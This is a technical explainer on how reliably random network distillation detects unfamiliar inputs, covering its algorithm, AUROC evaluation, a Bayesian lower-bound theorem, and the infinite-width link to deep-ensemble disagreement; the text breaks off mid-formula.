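# How Reliably Random Network Distillation Detects Unfamiliar Inputs

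## What random network distillation is and what is asked of it

Random network distillation (RND) is a method for scoring how unfamiliar an input is to a machine-learning system. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target network's outputs on the system's training data. If the predictor's error on an input is large, the input is probably unlike that data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to reward game-playing agents for reaching new states. Researchers have since used this error for other purposes, such as warning that a robot is about to fail, and some of these require much more of the method than the original use did.

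### The algorithm

Both networks take an input $x$ (a game screen, a photograph, a robot's sensor readings) and return a list of $K$ numbers. Call the target network $g$ and the predictor network $u$. The numbers from $g$ describe nothing in particular, since its weights are random, but the same input always yields the same numbers. Training adjusts the weights of $u$ by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that each reduce the error a little, so as to minimise

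$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{training data}} \| u(x) - g(x) \|^2 .$$

The score for a new input is the same squared difference. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, write it as an average over heads, a head being one output coordinate of the predictor paired with the same coordinate of the target:

$$\epsilon^2(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\big)^2 .$$

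Suppose there are two heads. On a training image, the target returns (0.4, −1.1) and the predictor returns (0.5, −1.0), so the RND error is (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.01. On a new image, the target returns (0.9, 0.2) and the predictor returns (0.1, −0.4), so the error is (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5. The calculation requires no labels or examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The networks can be small. The robot controller in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses two, each with 720 inputs, one hidden layer of 256 units and 128 outputs, or roughly 217,000 weights. Training the controller's predictor does not change the weights of the robot's policy, the network that chooses its actions.

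RND was originally used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward. In some games the reward comes so rarely that random play may never find it. One remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the game's own reward. If the game has few possible states, the bonus can be based on counts, such as $1/n$ or $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a state that the agent has visited $n$ times. Counting doesn't work for video screens, because most of them appear at most once. Burda and colleagues used the RND error instead. After the agent acts, both networks process the resulting screen, and the difference between their outputs is the bonus. After each batch of play, the algorithm updates the policy and trains the predictor on the screens from that batch, so the bonus for a place shrinks as the agent revisits it. The method beat the best earlier results on Montezuma's Revenge, a game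 notorious for sparse rewards. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard component of reinforcement learning.

An exploration bonus can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful. If the prediction error is high on a familiar screen, the agent wastes a little time there, and further training usually reduces the error. A safety monitor typically uses a predictor whose training has ended, so its mistakes persist.

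### Why a prediction error can be large

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error, and the list applies to any method that reads novelty from a network's mistakes:

1. Too little data. The predictor has seen few inputs like this one.
2. Randomness in the target. The quantity to be predicted varies by chance, so no amount of training removes the error.
3. A predictor unable to represent the target, because it is too limited or lacks information that the answer depends on.
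4. Failed optimisation. A good predictor exists among the possible settings of the weights, but training does not find it.

The error is useful as a novelty score only to the extent that it comes from a shortage of data. Randomness caused trouble for earlier exploration methods, many of which trained a network to predict the next screen from the current one and the agent's action. An agent rewarded for errors in these predictions will keep watching a television that shows static, or keep tossing a coin, because its predictions of random outcomes never improve.

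RND is designed to remove two sources of prediction error, randomness in the target and a predictor's inability to represent it. The target network is deterministic, so each input has one right answer. A television showing static could still cause some trouble, because every frame is a new input and the error falls only if the predictor generalises from one frame to the next. A predictor with the same architecture as the target can copy it perfectly, because it could have the same weights. A smaller predictor brings the representation problem back, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor slightly larger than the target to be safe. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, also has a deterministic target, but it may lack the capacity to reproduce it.

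Failed optimisation remains a source of error because gradient descent may not find a perfect copy of the target even when one exists. The predictor starts from different random weights and trains for a finite number of steps, mostly on common inputs. Its error can therefore stay large on a rare input even if that input is in the training data, and on inputs in regions where the target's outputs change sharply.

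All four items explain why an error might be large. The list omits the opposite fault, a small error on an unfamiliar input, though Burda and colleagues did raise it as an objection. A strong enough optimiser might find a predictor that matches the target on every possible input, which would make the score zero everywhere. They answered with a small experiment on handwritten digits in which this did not happen. Jeong and colleagues later showed the fault, which they call overgeneralisation, on toy data arranged in a ring, where the RND error stayed low in the empty middle, well away from any training point. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), where the input was 44 readings of a simulated agent's own state, the predictor matched the target almost immediately and the novelty score carried no usable safety information. That second case may partly reflect a simulation with little novelty, but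 the result is equally bad for someone relying on the score as an alarm.

### Three demands on one number

People use the RND error to rank inputs by novelty, to measure epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of data), and to predict that an agent will fail. Novelty, uncertainty and failure are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

Suppose a robot arm learned to stack cups in front of a white wall, and someone then hangs patterned wallpaper. The camera image is now unlike any training image, so a good novelty ranking puts it near the top. But if training produces policies that respond only to the cups, ten policies trained separately on the same demonstrations would all send the gripper to the same spot. There is little epistemic uncertainty about what to do, and the robot stacks the cups. If someone then removes the wallpaper and coats one cup with a film of oil too thin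 for the camera to detect, the image is familiar and the ten policies still agree, but the cup slips.

### Ranking inputs by novelty

A familiar, or in-distribution, input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), input comes from a different one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shifts, which change an input's appearance but not the correct answer, from semantic shifts, which introduce a new kind of thing. The wallpaper is a covariate shift, while a photograph of an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is a semantic shift. Whether an input is familiar depends on which distribution it came from, so a rare but familiar input can easily look stranger than an unfamiliar one.

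An engineer turns the score into an alarm by setting a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Most papers report the AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

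Suppose three familiar inputs have RND errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and three unfamiliar inputs have 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. That makes nine pairs. The unfamiliar input at 0.5 beats two of the familiar ones and loses to the one at 0.7. The inputs at 0.8 and 0.9 beat all three. So the AUROC is (2 + 3 + 3)/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half.) The name, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", comes from a second route to the same figure, which starts from the rates at each threshold:

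| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-alarm rate is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 8/9.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying all six by a thousand would leave it at 8/9. Römer and colleagues use the distance between the two outputs while others use the squared distance, but both give the same AUROC. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that the scores rank inputs well on one particular pair of datasets. It gives no reason to think that an error of 0.8 means twice as much ignorance as an error of 0.4, and it doesn't determine what threshold to use.

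### Measuring epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty normally shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and collecting more does not remove it. If a coin's bias is unknown, uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and the uncertainty about the next toss that would remain even if the bias were known is aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating either kind as absolute, since new information about a problem can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from outside the place where a system operates.

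Two reference methods recur in work on RND. One is the deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starts, whose disagreement on an input serves as the uncertainty score. It is simple and fairly dependable, but it requires a separate training run for each network. Much of RND's appeal is that it can substitute for an ensemble with less computation.

The other reference is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is $k = \exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the inputs in some chosen unit. Before any data, the variance at every point is 1. After one noise-free observation, the variance at distance $d$ from it falls to $1 - k^2$, which is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 one unit away and 0.9999 three units away. So the kernel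 determines how far from each data point the uncertainty is reduced. With the kernel fixed, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on their labels. RND, which never sees a label, could therefore conceivably measure epistemic uncertainty about a labelled task. Zanger and colleagues note that it had long been unclear which uncertainty the RND error measures, if any.

This demand is stricter than ranking because the size of the score has to mean something, yet researchers often test it by ranking. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty estimation, describes OOD detection, scored by AUROC, as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The proxy is imperfect, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a network trained on handwritten digits that is uncertain about some digits and confident about some pictures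 of clothing. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, a classifier's epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks on more and more images, its epistemic uncertainty became worse at picking out unfamiliar ones. Their argument concerns uncertainty over class labels, so it does not carry over directly to RND. It is still a good reason not to take success at detection as proof of a sound uncertainty estimate, or a sound estimate as proof of success at detection.

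### Predicting failure

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) formally defines this demand. For a model $f$ and a correct answer $\Omega(x)$, the model's scope is the set of inputs where $f(x) = \Omega(x)$. A perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly the inputs outside this set, and therefore depends on $f$. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) separate this task from OOD monitoring because a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones.

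RND has no access to $\Omega$, and in its simplest form it has no access to $f$ either. A predictor trained on raw camera images gives an image the same score whether a skilled policy or a broken one controls the robot. Training it on the policy's embeddings (the features the policy computes from an image) ties the score to what the policy responds to, but not to whether the task succeeds. The choice of training data can add some information about success. *OLED* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, trains its RND baseline only on successful rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in most of its tests, so a large error means that an input is unlike past successes. For one dataset, it trains one predictor on successes and another on failures, then compares their errors.

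Other work gives RND a more limited role. Römer and colleagues argue that a pure novelty detector fires in any new situation, including those the policy can handle, so they raise an alarm only when the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. *Venture* (2026) likewise uses RND to measure novelty, and measures competence and the spread of sampled actions separately. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses RND only as a diagnostic while robot policies continue training online. On a simulated kitchen task, lower novelty early on was associated with smaller failures. On a door task, about 95% of the measured states counted as novel under every method, but the policy had been weak from the start and had little performance to lose. The paper claims only an association between novelty and failure, not causation.

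## Theory: a lower bound on the error from Bayesian inference

We cannot observe epistemic uncertainty directly, so we need a reference value to judge whether the RND error measures it. Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process provides one. It starts with a prior, which is a distribution over functions before any data are seen, and keeps the functions that fit the observed values. These functions make up the posterior, and their mean and variance at an input are called the posterior mean and posterior variance. *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek et al., 2020) proves that if the target network is drawn at random from the prior, the RND error at any input is on average at least as large as the posterior variance. The paper calls such an estimate conservative because it may overstate the Bayesian uncertainty but on average never understates it.

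An earlier paper, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018), built ensembles in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. It proved that the approach is efficient for linear models but gave only experiments for nonlinear ones. Burda and colleagues noticed that setting every label to zero reduces this approach to RND. The trainable network must then learn the negative of the random one, which amounts to copying it, and each head acts as one member of the ensemble. On this reading, the RND error measures uncertainty about predicting the constant zero. For a Gaussian process, zeros work as well as any other labels because the posterior variance does not depend on the labels.

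### The decomposition and its proof

Take a single head. Let $D$ stand for the target's values at the training inputs, and let $m(x)$ and $v(x)$ be the posterior mean and posterior variance of $g(x)$ given $D$. Then at every input $x$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-g(x))^2\big] = v(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[(u(x)-m(x))^2\big].$$

The average is over random targets and anything random in training, such as the predictor's starting weights. The last term is the mean squared difference between the predictor and the posterior mean. It can't be negative, so the expected error is at least $v(x)$.

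The proof takes four steps.

1. Hold $D$ and the random choices in training fixed. Training is now a definite calculation, so $u(x)$ is a single number. The target's value $g(x)$ is still uncertain, with mean $m(x)$ and variance $v(x)$.
2. Split the error as $u-g = (u-m)+(m-g)$ and square it:
$$(u-g)^2 = (u-m)^2 + 2(u-m)(m-g) + (m-g)^2.$$
3. Average over the targets that agree with $D$. The term $(u-m)^2$ is constant and stays as it is. The term $(m-g)^2$ averages to $v$, by the definition of variance. In the middle term, $2(u-m)$ is constant and $m-g$ averages to zero, because $m$ is the mean of $g$. So the middle term vanishes and $v+(u-m)^2$ remains.
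4. Average over $D$ and the random choices in training. In a Gaussian process $v$ is the same for every possible $D$, so this last average leaves it unchanged and gives the formula.

The arithmetic is easy to check in a small case with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, one training input where the target's value is $y$, and a test input one unit away. The correlation is 0.6065, so the posterior mean is $0.6065\,y$ and the posterior variance is 0.632. If the predictor returns $y$ everywhere, the mean squared gap between its prediction and the posterior mean is $(1-0.6065)^2 = 0.155$, since $y^2$ averages 1. The expected error should therefore be $0.155 + 0.632 = 0.787$. Calculating it directly, with $g$ as the target's value at the test input, gives the same result, $\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.6065 = 0.787$. A predictor that always returns 0 has a mean squared gap of 0.368 and an expected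 error of 1. Only a predictor that returns $0.6065\,y$ at the test input reaches the minimum of 0.632.

The proof applies to any predictor, even a lookup table, however it is trained, as long as all its information about $g(x)$ comes through $D$. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error given $D$, so no learning algorithm can beat it on average. The theorem would fail if the predictor got information about $g(x)$ in another way, for instance by being initialised with the target's weights.

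The Gaussian assumption matters only in step 4. For any other random function with finite variance the same argument works, but the first term becomes the posterior variance averaged over possible values of $D$. Real target networks are approximately Gaussian if they are wide, since each output adds up many small contributions with independent random weights. The architecture and the distribution of the weights then fix the kernel. Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, accordingly describe the 2020 result as an upper bound on a posterior relative to the kernel of random initialisation. (An upper bound on the posterior variance and a lower bound on the expected error are the same inequality.)

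### One random target

The theorem concerns the average error over many target networks, but an engineer normally draws one and keeps it. The error from that one target can be too low even though the average never is. Suppose the predictor equals the posterior mean exactly, so that the gap is zero. For one head, $u-g$ is then a normal variable with variance $v$. Its square averages $v$, but it falls below $v$ in 68% of draws and below $v/100$ in about 8%.

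With 128 independent heads, the number of outputs in the robot controller described earlier, the averaged error still falls below $v$ slightly more than half the time, but it rarely falls far below because its standard deviation is only 12.5% of $v$. The heads of a real network share hidden layers and may not be independent, which is one reason to average over several target-predictor pairs.

Ciosek and colleagues also state a corollary for a finite number of draws, and as printed it contains a slip. Let $S$ be the average squared error actually computed at $x$, and let $V$ be an upper bound on the variance of $S$. The corollary gives $v(x) \le S + V/\sqrt{\delta}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The natural proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean:

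$$\Pr\big(|S-\mathbb{E}[S]| \ge t\big) \le V/t^2.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives $t = \sqrt{V/\delta}$, so the correct statement is

$$v(x) \le \mathbb{E}[S] \le S + \sqrt{V/\delta}.$$

The margin needs the square root of $V$. If the outputs were in metres, $S$ would be in square metres and $V$ in metres to the fourth power, so the two can't be added.

The slip can make the corollary false. Suppose $v = 1$, the predictor has no gap and there are 200 independent heads, so that $V = 2/200 = 0.01$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the printed margin is 0.045. $S$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, so $S + 0.045$ is below 1 in about a third of draws, but under the corollary this should happen in at most one in twenty. The corrected margin of 0.447 is safe, but too wide to be of much use for comparing inputs whose uncertainties differ by less than that. The slip doesn't affect the decomposition,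 because the decomposition only concerns the expectation.

### A valid bound with the wrong ranking

Suppose a predictor ignores its training data and returns 10 for every input. Under the kernel above, the target's value has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, so the expected error is $100 + 1 = 101$ at every input, in the training set or not. The error is far above the bound, but the score contains no information about novelty.

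A less extreme failure can reverse the order of two inputs. The numbers here are invented:

| Input | Posterior variance | Mean squared gap | Expected RND error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but familiar | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both errors exceed the posterior variance, as the bound requires, but the familiar input has the higher error because the predictor fits it badly. In general, the expected errors are in the right order only if the unfamiliar input's extra variance is larger than the familiar input's extra gap between error and variance. Here the extra variance is 0.39 and the extra gap is 0.55, so the condition fails.

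The training loss might not give any warning. If the rare input is one of 10,000 in the training set, its error of 0.61 adds only 0.00006 to the average. At a new input, the user sees only the sum of the variance and the gap, and can't tell how much each contributes. Some gap generally remains even after ideal training. Zanger and colleagues find that for very wide networks, the ordinary RND error is not a Bayesian posterior variance unless one redesigns the target.

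"Conservative" is a slightly misleading word for an alarm based on this error, because it suggests that the alarm errs towards caution. The error does overestimate the posterior variance on average. But if errors on familiar inputs are inflated too, the engineer has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and the alarm can then miss unfamiliar inputs whose errors are just above their posterior variance.

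One way around the problem is to estimate the posterior variance itself, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues do. They train several predictors on patterns calculated from the kernel (its leading eigenvectors at the training inputs) and subtract the variance those patterns explain from the prior variance. They use a different kernel, which describes how wide networks change during training. With only a few patterns, the calculation again gives an upper bound, but one that doesn't depend on drawing a favourable target. Their evidence is a one-dimensional regression problem, where the result from five predictors looked similar to the exact answer.

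### What happens with more data

The lower bound would still hold if the error never fell at all. Ciosek and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call concentration: the uncertainty estimate tends to zero as the training set grows. The main assumptions are that

- the average squared error on the training set equals the assumed noise variance, however large the set becomes;
- the predictor's outputs stay within a fixed range; and
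- the predictor is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant $L$, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$.

The noise variance accounts for randomness in the observed values, and subtracting it from the error gives the estimate that tends to zero. The RND target is deterministic, so a user may set the noise variance to zero, and the training loss must then reach zero as well.

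In the case without noise, the Lipschitz condition limits the error near the training data. Suppose the target is also Lipschitz with the same $L$, and let $x_i$ be the training input nearest to a test input $x$, at distance $r$. The predictor and target agree at $x_i$, and each changes by at most $Lr$ between $x_i$ and $x$. They therefore differ at $x$ by at most $2Lr$, and the squared error is at most $4L^2r^2$. With $L = 2$, this bound is 0.16 for $r = 0.1$ and 0.0016 for $r = 0.01$. Without such a condition, a predictor could match the target at every training point and still be far from it between them.

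This argument covers familiar inputs, meaning those whose neighbourhoods fill up with training data. For an input far from all the data, $r$ stays large and the upper bound of $4L^2r^2$ allows almost any error. This bound can also shrink slowly as data is added, because halving the typical distance to the nearest training point in a ten-dimensional region takes roughly $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as much data.

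The first assumption, that training succeeds, is the demanding one. It means the concentration theorem leaves out errors caused by failed optimisation. The theorem explains why a well-trained predictor should eventually give low scores to familiar inputs, but it gives no guarantee when the training loss has levelled off above the assumed noise.

### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

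Burda and colleagues tested the objection that the predictor might copy the target everywhere. They trained predictors on mixtures of handwritten zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images, and measured the error on unseen images of the other digit. The error fell as that digit became more common in training. If the predictors had copied the target everywhere, the error would have been near zero even when the digit was rare. Ordinary gradient descent therefore did not make the predictors copy the target everywhere on this dataset, but it might on others.

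Ciosek and colleagues consider a case where the predictor copies the target completely. The target is a random straight line, $g(x) = ax + b$, and the predictor is also a straight line. Suppose $a = 2$ and $b = -1$, and the training inputs are 1 and 3. The target's values there are 1 and 5. Only one line passes through both points, so a fully trained predictor has slope 2 and intercept −1, and its error is zero at every input, including $x = 1000$.

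They reply that a Bayesian who started with the same prior would be equally certain. This is correct. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent normal variables with variance 1. After the single observation at $x = 1$, the posterior variance at $x$ is $(x-1)^2/2$, which is about 499,000 at $x = 1000$. After the second observation, at $x = 3$, the variance is zero everywhere, and the lower bound holds as $0 \ge 0$.

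The reply is a complete defence of the theorem but a weaker defence of RND, because nobody who uses RND believes that the world is as simple as the target network. The Bayesian in the example is certain of her predictions because she is certain that the function is a line. An engineer with a linear target has no such belief about the robot or the classifier, but still gets a score of zero at $x = 1000$.

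The theorem does rule out systematic copying when the prior leaves some posterior variance away from the data, as the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$ does. If the error at an input were zero for nearly every target, its expectation would be close to zero too, below the bound. It is less clear whether finite networks leave any such variance. The robot controller's target has roughly 217,000 weights and 128 outputs, so each training input supplies 128 equations. By a simple count, about 1,700 sufficiently varied inputs give as many equations as unknown weights, much as two points do for a line. This count doesn't prove that the data determine the function the target computes, and solving such equations is very hard. But if the data do determine it, the exact posterior variance is zero everywhere, and the lower bound is zero too. Any useful error on unfamiliar inputs would then come from the gap term,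 because gradient descent fails to find the copy. Burda and colleagues' experiment is relevant to that failure, which the theorem doesn't address.

### The bound is only as good as the prior

Even when the posterior variance is positive, it need not be larger on unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Data from one function rules out the other, so uncertainty disappears at every input, including those far from the data.

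With the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, the posterior variance does track familiarity. To explain why, D'Angelo and Henning write the posterior variance as the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the kernel's values between the test input and each training input. The prior variance is the same everywhere, and the sum resembles a standard estimate of how densely the training data lie around the test input, so the uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the data density. They add that the density estimate probably gets much worse as the number of input dimensions rises.

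This explanation does not hold for common networks. A ReLU network, whose hidden units pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, has a prior variance that varies with the input. D'Angelo and Henning also did not find that its kernel behaves like a measure of distance. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair and exact inference for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. The most uncertain familiar digit had a much higher posterior standard deviation than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Because this comparison uses only the two extremes, it shows that the scores overlap, but not that the ranking is poor overall.

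D'Angelo and Henning study Bayesian networks for labelled tasks, but their result also applies to RND because the quantity is the same $v(x)$. If RND had a target with that prior and a perfect predictor with no gap, its expected error would put that pair of images in the same wrong order, and more training could not fix it. They also cite the 2020 paper among several that test new methods on OOD detection. They think this practice creates a false impression that the exact posterior is good at OOD detection. The criticism seems fair for methods justified only by their closeness to a posterior. Ciosek and colleagues report better results than deep ensembles on image tasks, but the lower bound doesn't predict that success.

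One advantage of RND over a Bayesian network is that its target has no part in the task, so a designer can choose it purely for detection. A Bayesian network uses the same prior for prediction and uncertainty, so its designer faces a trade-off. When D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors on data with a repeating pattern, a periodic prior halved the average test error, from 0.029 to 0.014 (with a large spread between runs), but the network's uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. An RND designer can choose cosine activations, for example, which give a wide network a kernel close to $\exp(-d^2/2)$ on moderate inputs. The predictor still has to learn the resulting target, and if it can't, the gap grows.

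## Theory: the error of very wide networks matches ensemble disagreement

The lower bound holds for any predictor, so it does not determine how far the error exceeds the posterior variance. Calculating the excess requires knowing how gradient descent changes a particular network. This analysis is manageable for networks with extremely wide hidden layers, and Zanger and colleagues applied it to RND in a paper for the August 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They prove that in the limit of infinite width, half the RND error has the same distribution as the disagreement within a deep ensemble. They also redesign the target so that the errors become samples from a Bayesian posterior.

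### How a training step at one input moves the output at another

Suppose a network $f$ returns a value at the training input $x'$ that is too high by $e$. Gradient descent adjusts every weight a little to correct this, and the same weights also affect the output at other inputs. Let $\nabla f(x)$ be the gradient at $x$, a list of how strongly each weight affects the output there. A step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error changes the weights by $-\eta\, e\, \nabla f(x')$. For a small step, the output at another input $x$ then changes by

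$$-\eta\, e\, \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = -\eta\, e\, \Theta(x,x').$$

The dot product $\Theta(x,x')$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weights that strongly affect the output at $x'$ also strongly affect the output at $x$, and in the same direction.

A straight line, $f(x) = ax + b$, is the simplest case. Its gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(x, 1)$, so $\Theta(x,x') = xx' + 1$. If the line is too high by 2 at $x' = 1$ and the step size is 0.1, the step lowers $a$ and $b$ by 0.2 each. The output at $x = 3$ then falls by $0.2 \times 3 + 0.2 = 0.8$. The formula gives the same figure, since $\Theta(3,1) = 4$ and $0.1 \times 2 \times 4 = 0.8$.

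For a line, the tangent kernel never changes. In an ordinary network, it depends on the weights, so it differs between random starts and changes during training. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start. It also stays constant during training because each of the many weights has to move only a tiny distance. The network then behaves like a linear function of its weights.

A second kernel, $\kappa(x,x')$, describes the untrained network $f_0$. It is the average of $f_0(x)f_0(x')$ over random starting weights. At infinite width, untrained networks form a Gaussian process with this kernel. Since the RND target is an untrained network, $\kappa$ is also the prior in the lower bound.

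### From the starting error to the final error

Take one head, with one training input $x_1$ and a test input $x$. Before training, the error is $\epsilon_0(x) = u_0(x) - g(x)$, the difference between two random functions. Each training step changes the error at $x$ by $q$ times as much as the error at $x_1$, where

$$q = \frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}.$$

The ratio is the same at every step because the kernel is constant. Training continues until the error at $x_1$ is zero, so the final error at $x$ is

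$$\epsilon_\infty(x) = \epsilon_0(x) - q\,\epsilon_0(x_1).$$

For a whole training set $X$, a row of coefficients $Q = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ replaces $q$. The inverse matrix prevents double counting when training inputs are similar.

A member of a deep ensemble learns in the same way, with task labels $Y$ in place of the target's outputs:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + Q\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

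Equation 6 in the paper's main text has a minus sign in front of $Q$, which the appendix corrects. The error is visible at a training input, where $Q$ picks out that input's own label. If the network starts at 0.3 and the label is 1, the correct formula gives 1, as it should after training, but the printed one gives −0.4. The paper's variance formulas use the correct sign.

The variance of $f_\infty(x)$ over random starts follows by multiplying out the terms and replacing each average product of starting outputs with $\kappa$:

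$$V(x) = \kappa(x,x) - 2\,Q\,\kappa(X,x) + Q\,\kappa(X,X)\,Q^{\top}.$$

This is the disagreement within an infinitely large ensemble. For RND, the starting error is the difference between two independent random functions, $u_0$ and $g$. If predictor and target have the same architecture and draw their weights from the same distribution, each contributes $\kappa$, so the starting error has kernel $2\kappa$. Every term in the formula doubles:

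$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_\infty(x)-g(x))^2\big] = 2V(x).$$

Half the expected RND error therefore equals the ensemble variance. Corollary 3.2 of the paper omits the factor of 1/2 and equates the error with $V$, although its proof sketch divides by 2 and Theorem 3.4 includes the factor. Zanger's (2026) doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats both mistakes.

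The missing factor doesn't change any ranking, but someone who reads the RND error as a variance would get a standard deviation that is 41% too large. The corollary would be correct as printed if the predictor's output started at zero everywhere, because only the target would then contribute to the starting error. Subtracting the predictor's untrained output from its current output achieves this, a technique the thesis describes for another method.

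### An example with one training input

Suppose the prior variances are 1, the prior correlation between the two inputs is 0.9, and the tangent-kernel ratio $q$ is 0.8. The ensemble variance at the test input is $1 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.8^2 = 0.20$, so the expected RND error is 0.40. The Bayesian posterior variance under $\kappa$ is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

These figures agree with the lower bound. The expected error is the posterior variance plus the mean squared gap between the predictor and the posterior mean. The posterior mean is $0.9\,g(x_1)$, while the trained predictor returns $0.8\,g(x_1)$ plus a remainder from its random initialization, $u_0(x) - 0.8\,u_0(x_1)$. This remainder has variance 0.20, and using 0.8 instead of the optimal 0.9 adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Adding the posterior variance of 0.19 gives an expected error of $0.19 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.40$.

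Almost all of the gap comes from the predictor's random initialization, even though training has succeeded perfectly. More generally, $V$ is the expected squared error of estimating $g(x)$ from the training values with the coefficients $Q$. The posterior mean uses the best coefficients, so $V$ can't be smaller than the posterior variance. The expected RND error in this limit is therefore at least twice the posterior variance.

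Ensemble variance and posterior variance can also rank inputs differently. The second row below uses invented numbers for another test input:

| Prior correlation | Tangent-kernel ratio | Posterior variance | Ensemble variance | Expected RND error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The second input is more strongly correlated with the training input, so a Bayesian is more certain about it. But a correction at the training input carries over to it less well, so the ensemble members disagree more there. RND's error is also higher at the second input, so RND ranks the two inputs in the opposite order to the Bayesian.

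### Why the task's labels have no effect

The formula for $V$ does not contain $Y$. The labels enter an ensemble member's prediction only through $QY$, which is the same for every member, so changing them shifts every prediction by the same amount. In the example, changing the training label from 1 to 1,000 moves the average prediction at the test input from 0.8 to 800, but the variance stays at 0.20. RND's error can therefore match the ensemble's disagreement without using the labels.

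One limitation of an infinitely wide ensemble is that its disagreement depends only on where the training inputs are, not on their labels. If two neighbouring training inputs have very different labels, the ensemble doesn't become less confident about the inputs between them, although a person probably would.

The result is exact only for networks that minimise squared error. Classifiers usually minimise a different loss, and for general losses *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) finds the distribution of an infinitely wide ensemble intractable and approximates it with a Gaussian, using the curvature of the loss at the solution. That curvature is constant for squared error, but for a typical classification loss it varies with the network's predictions, which depend on the labels. RND always trains on squared error, so the theory still describes its error, but it does not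 exactly describe the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers.

### Noise from a finite number of heads

$2V(x)$ is an average over all random starts, but a user has only one target and one predictor, each with $K$ heads. Zanger and colleagues prove that the heads' errors are independent at infinite width, even though the heads share hidden layers. Each head has its own last-layer weights, and products of two heads' independent weights average to zero over a very wide layer. For the same reason, the tangent kernel between two different heads goes to zero, so training one head doesn't change another's output.

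At a given input, the heads' errors are then $K$ independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance $2V$. The average of their squares follows a scaled chi-squared law:

$$\epsilon^2(x) \sim \frac{2V(x)}{K}\,\chi^2_K,$$

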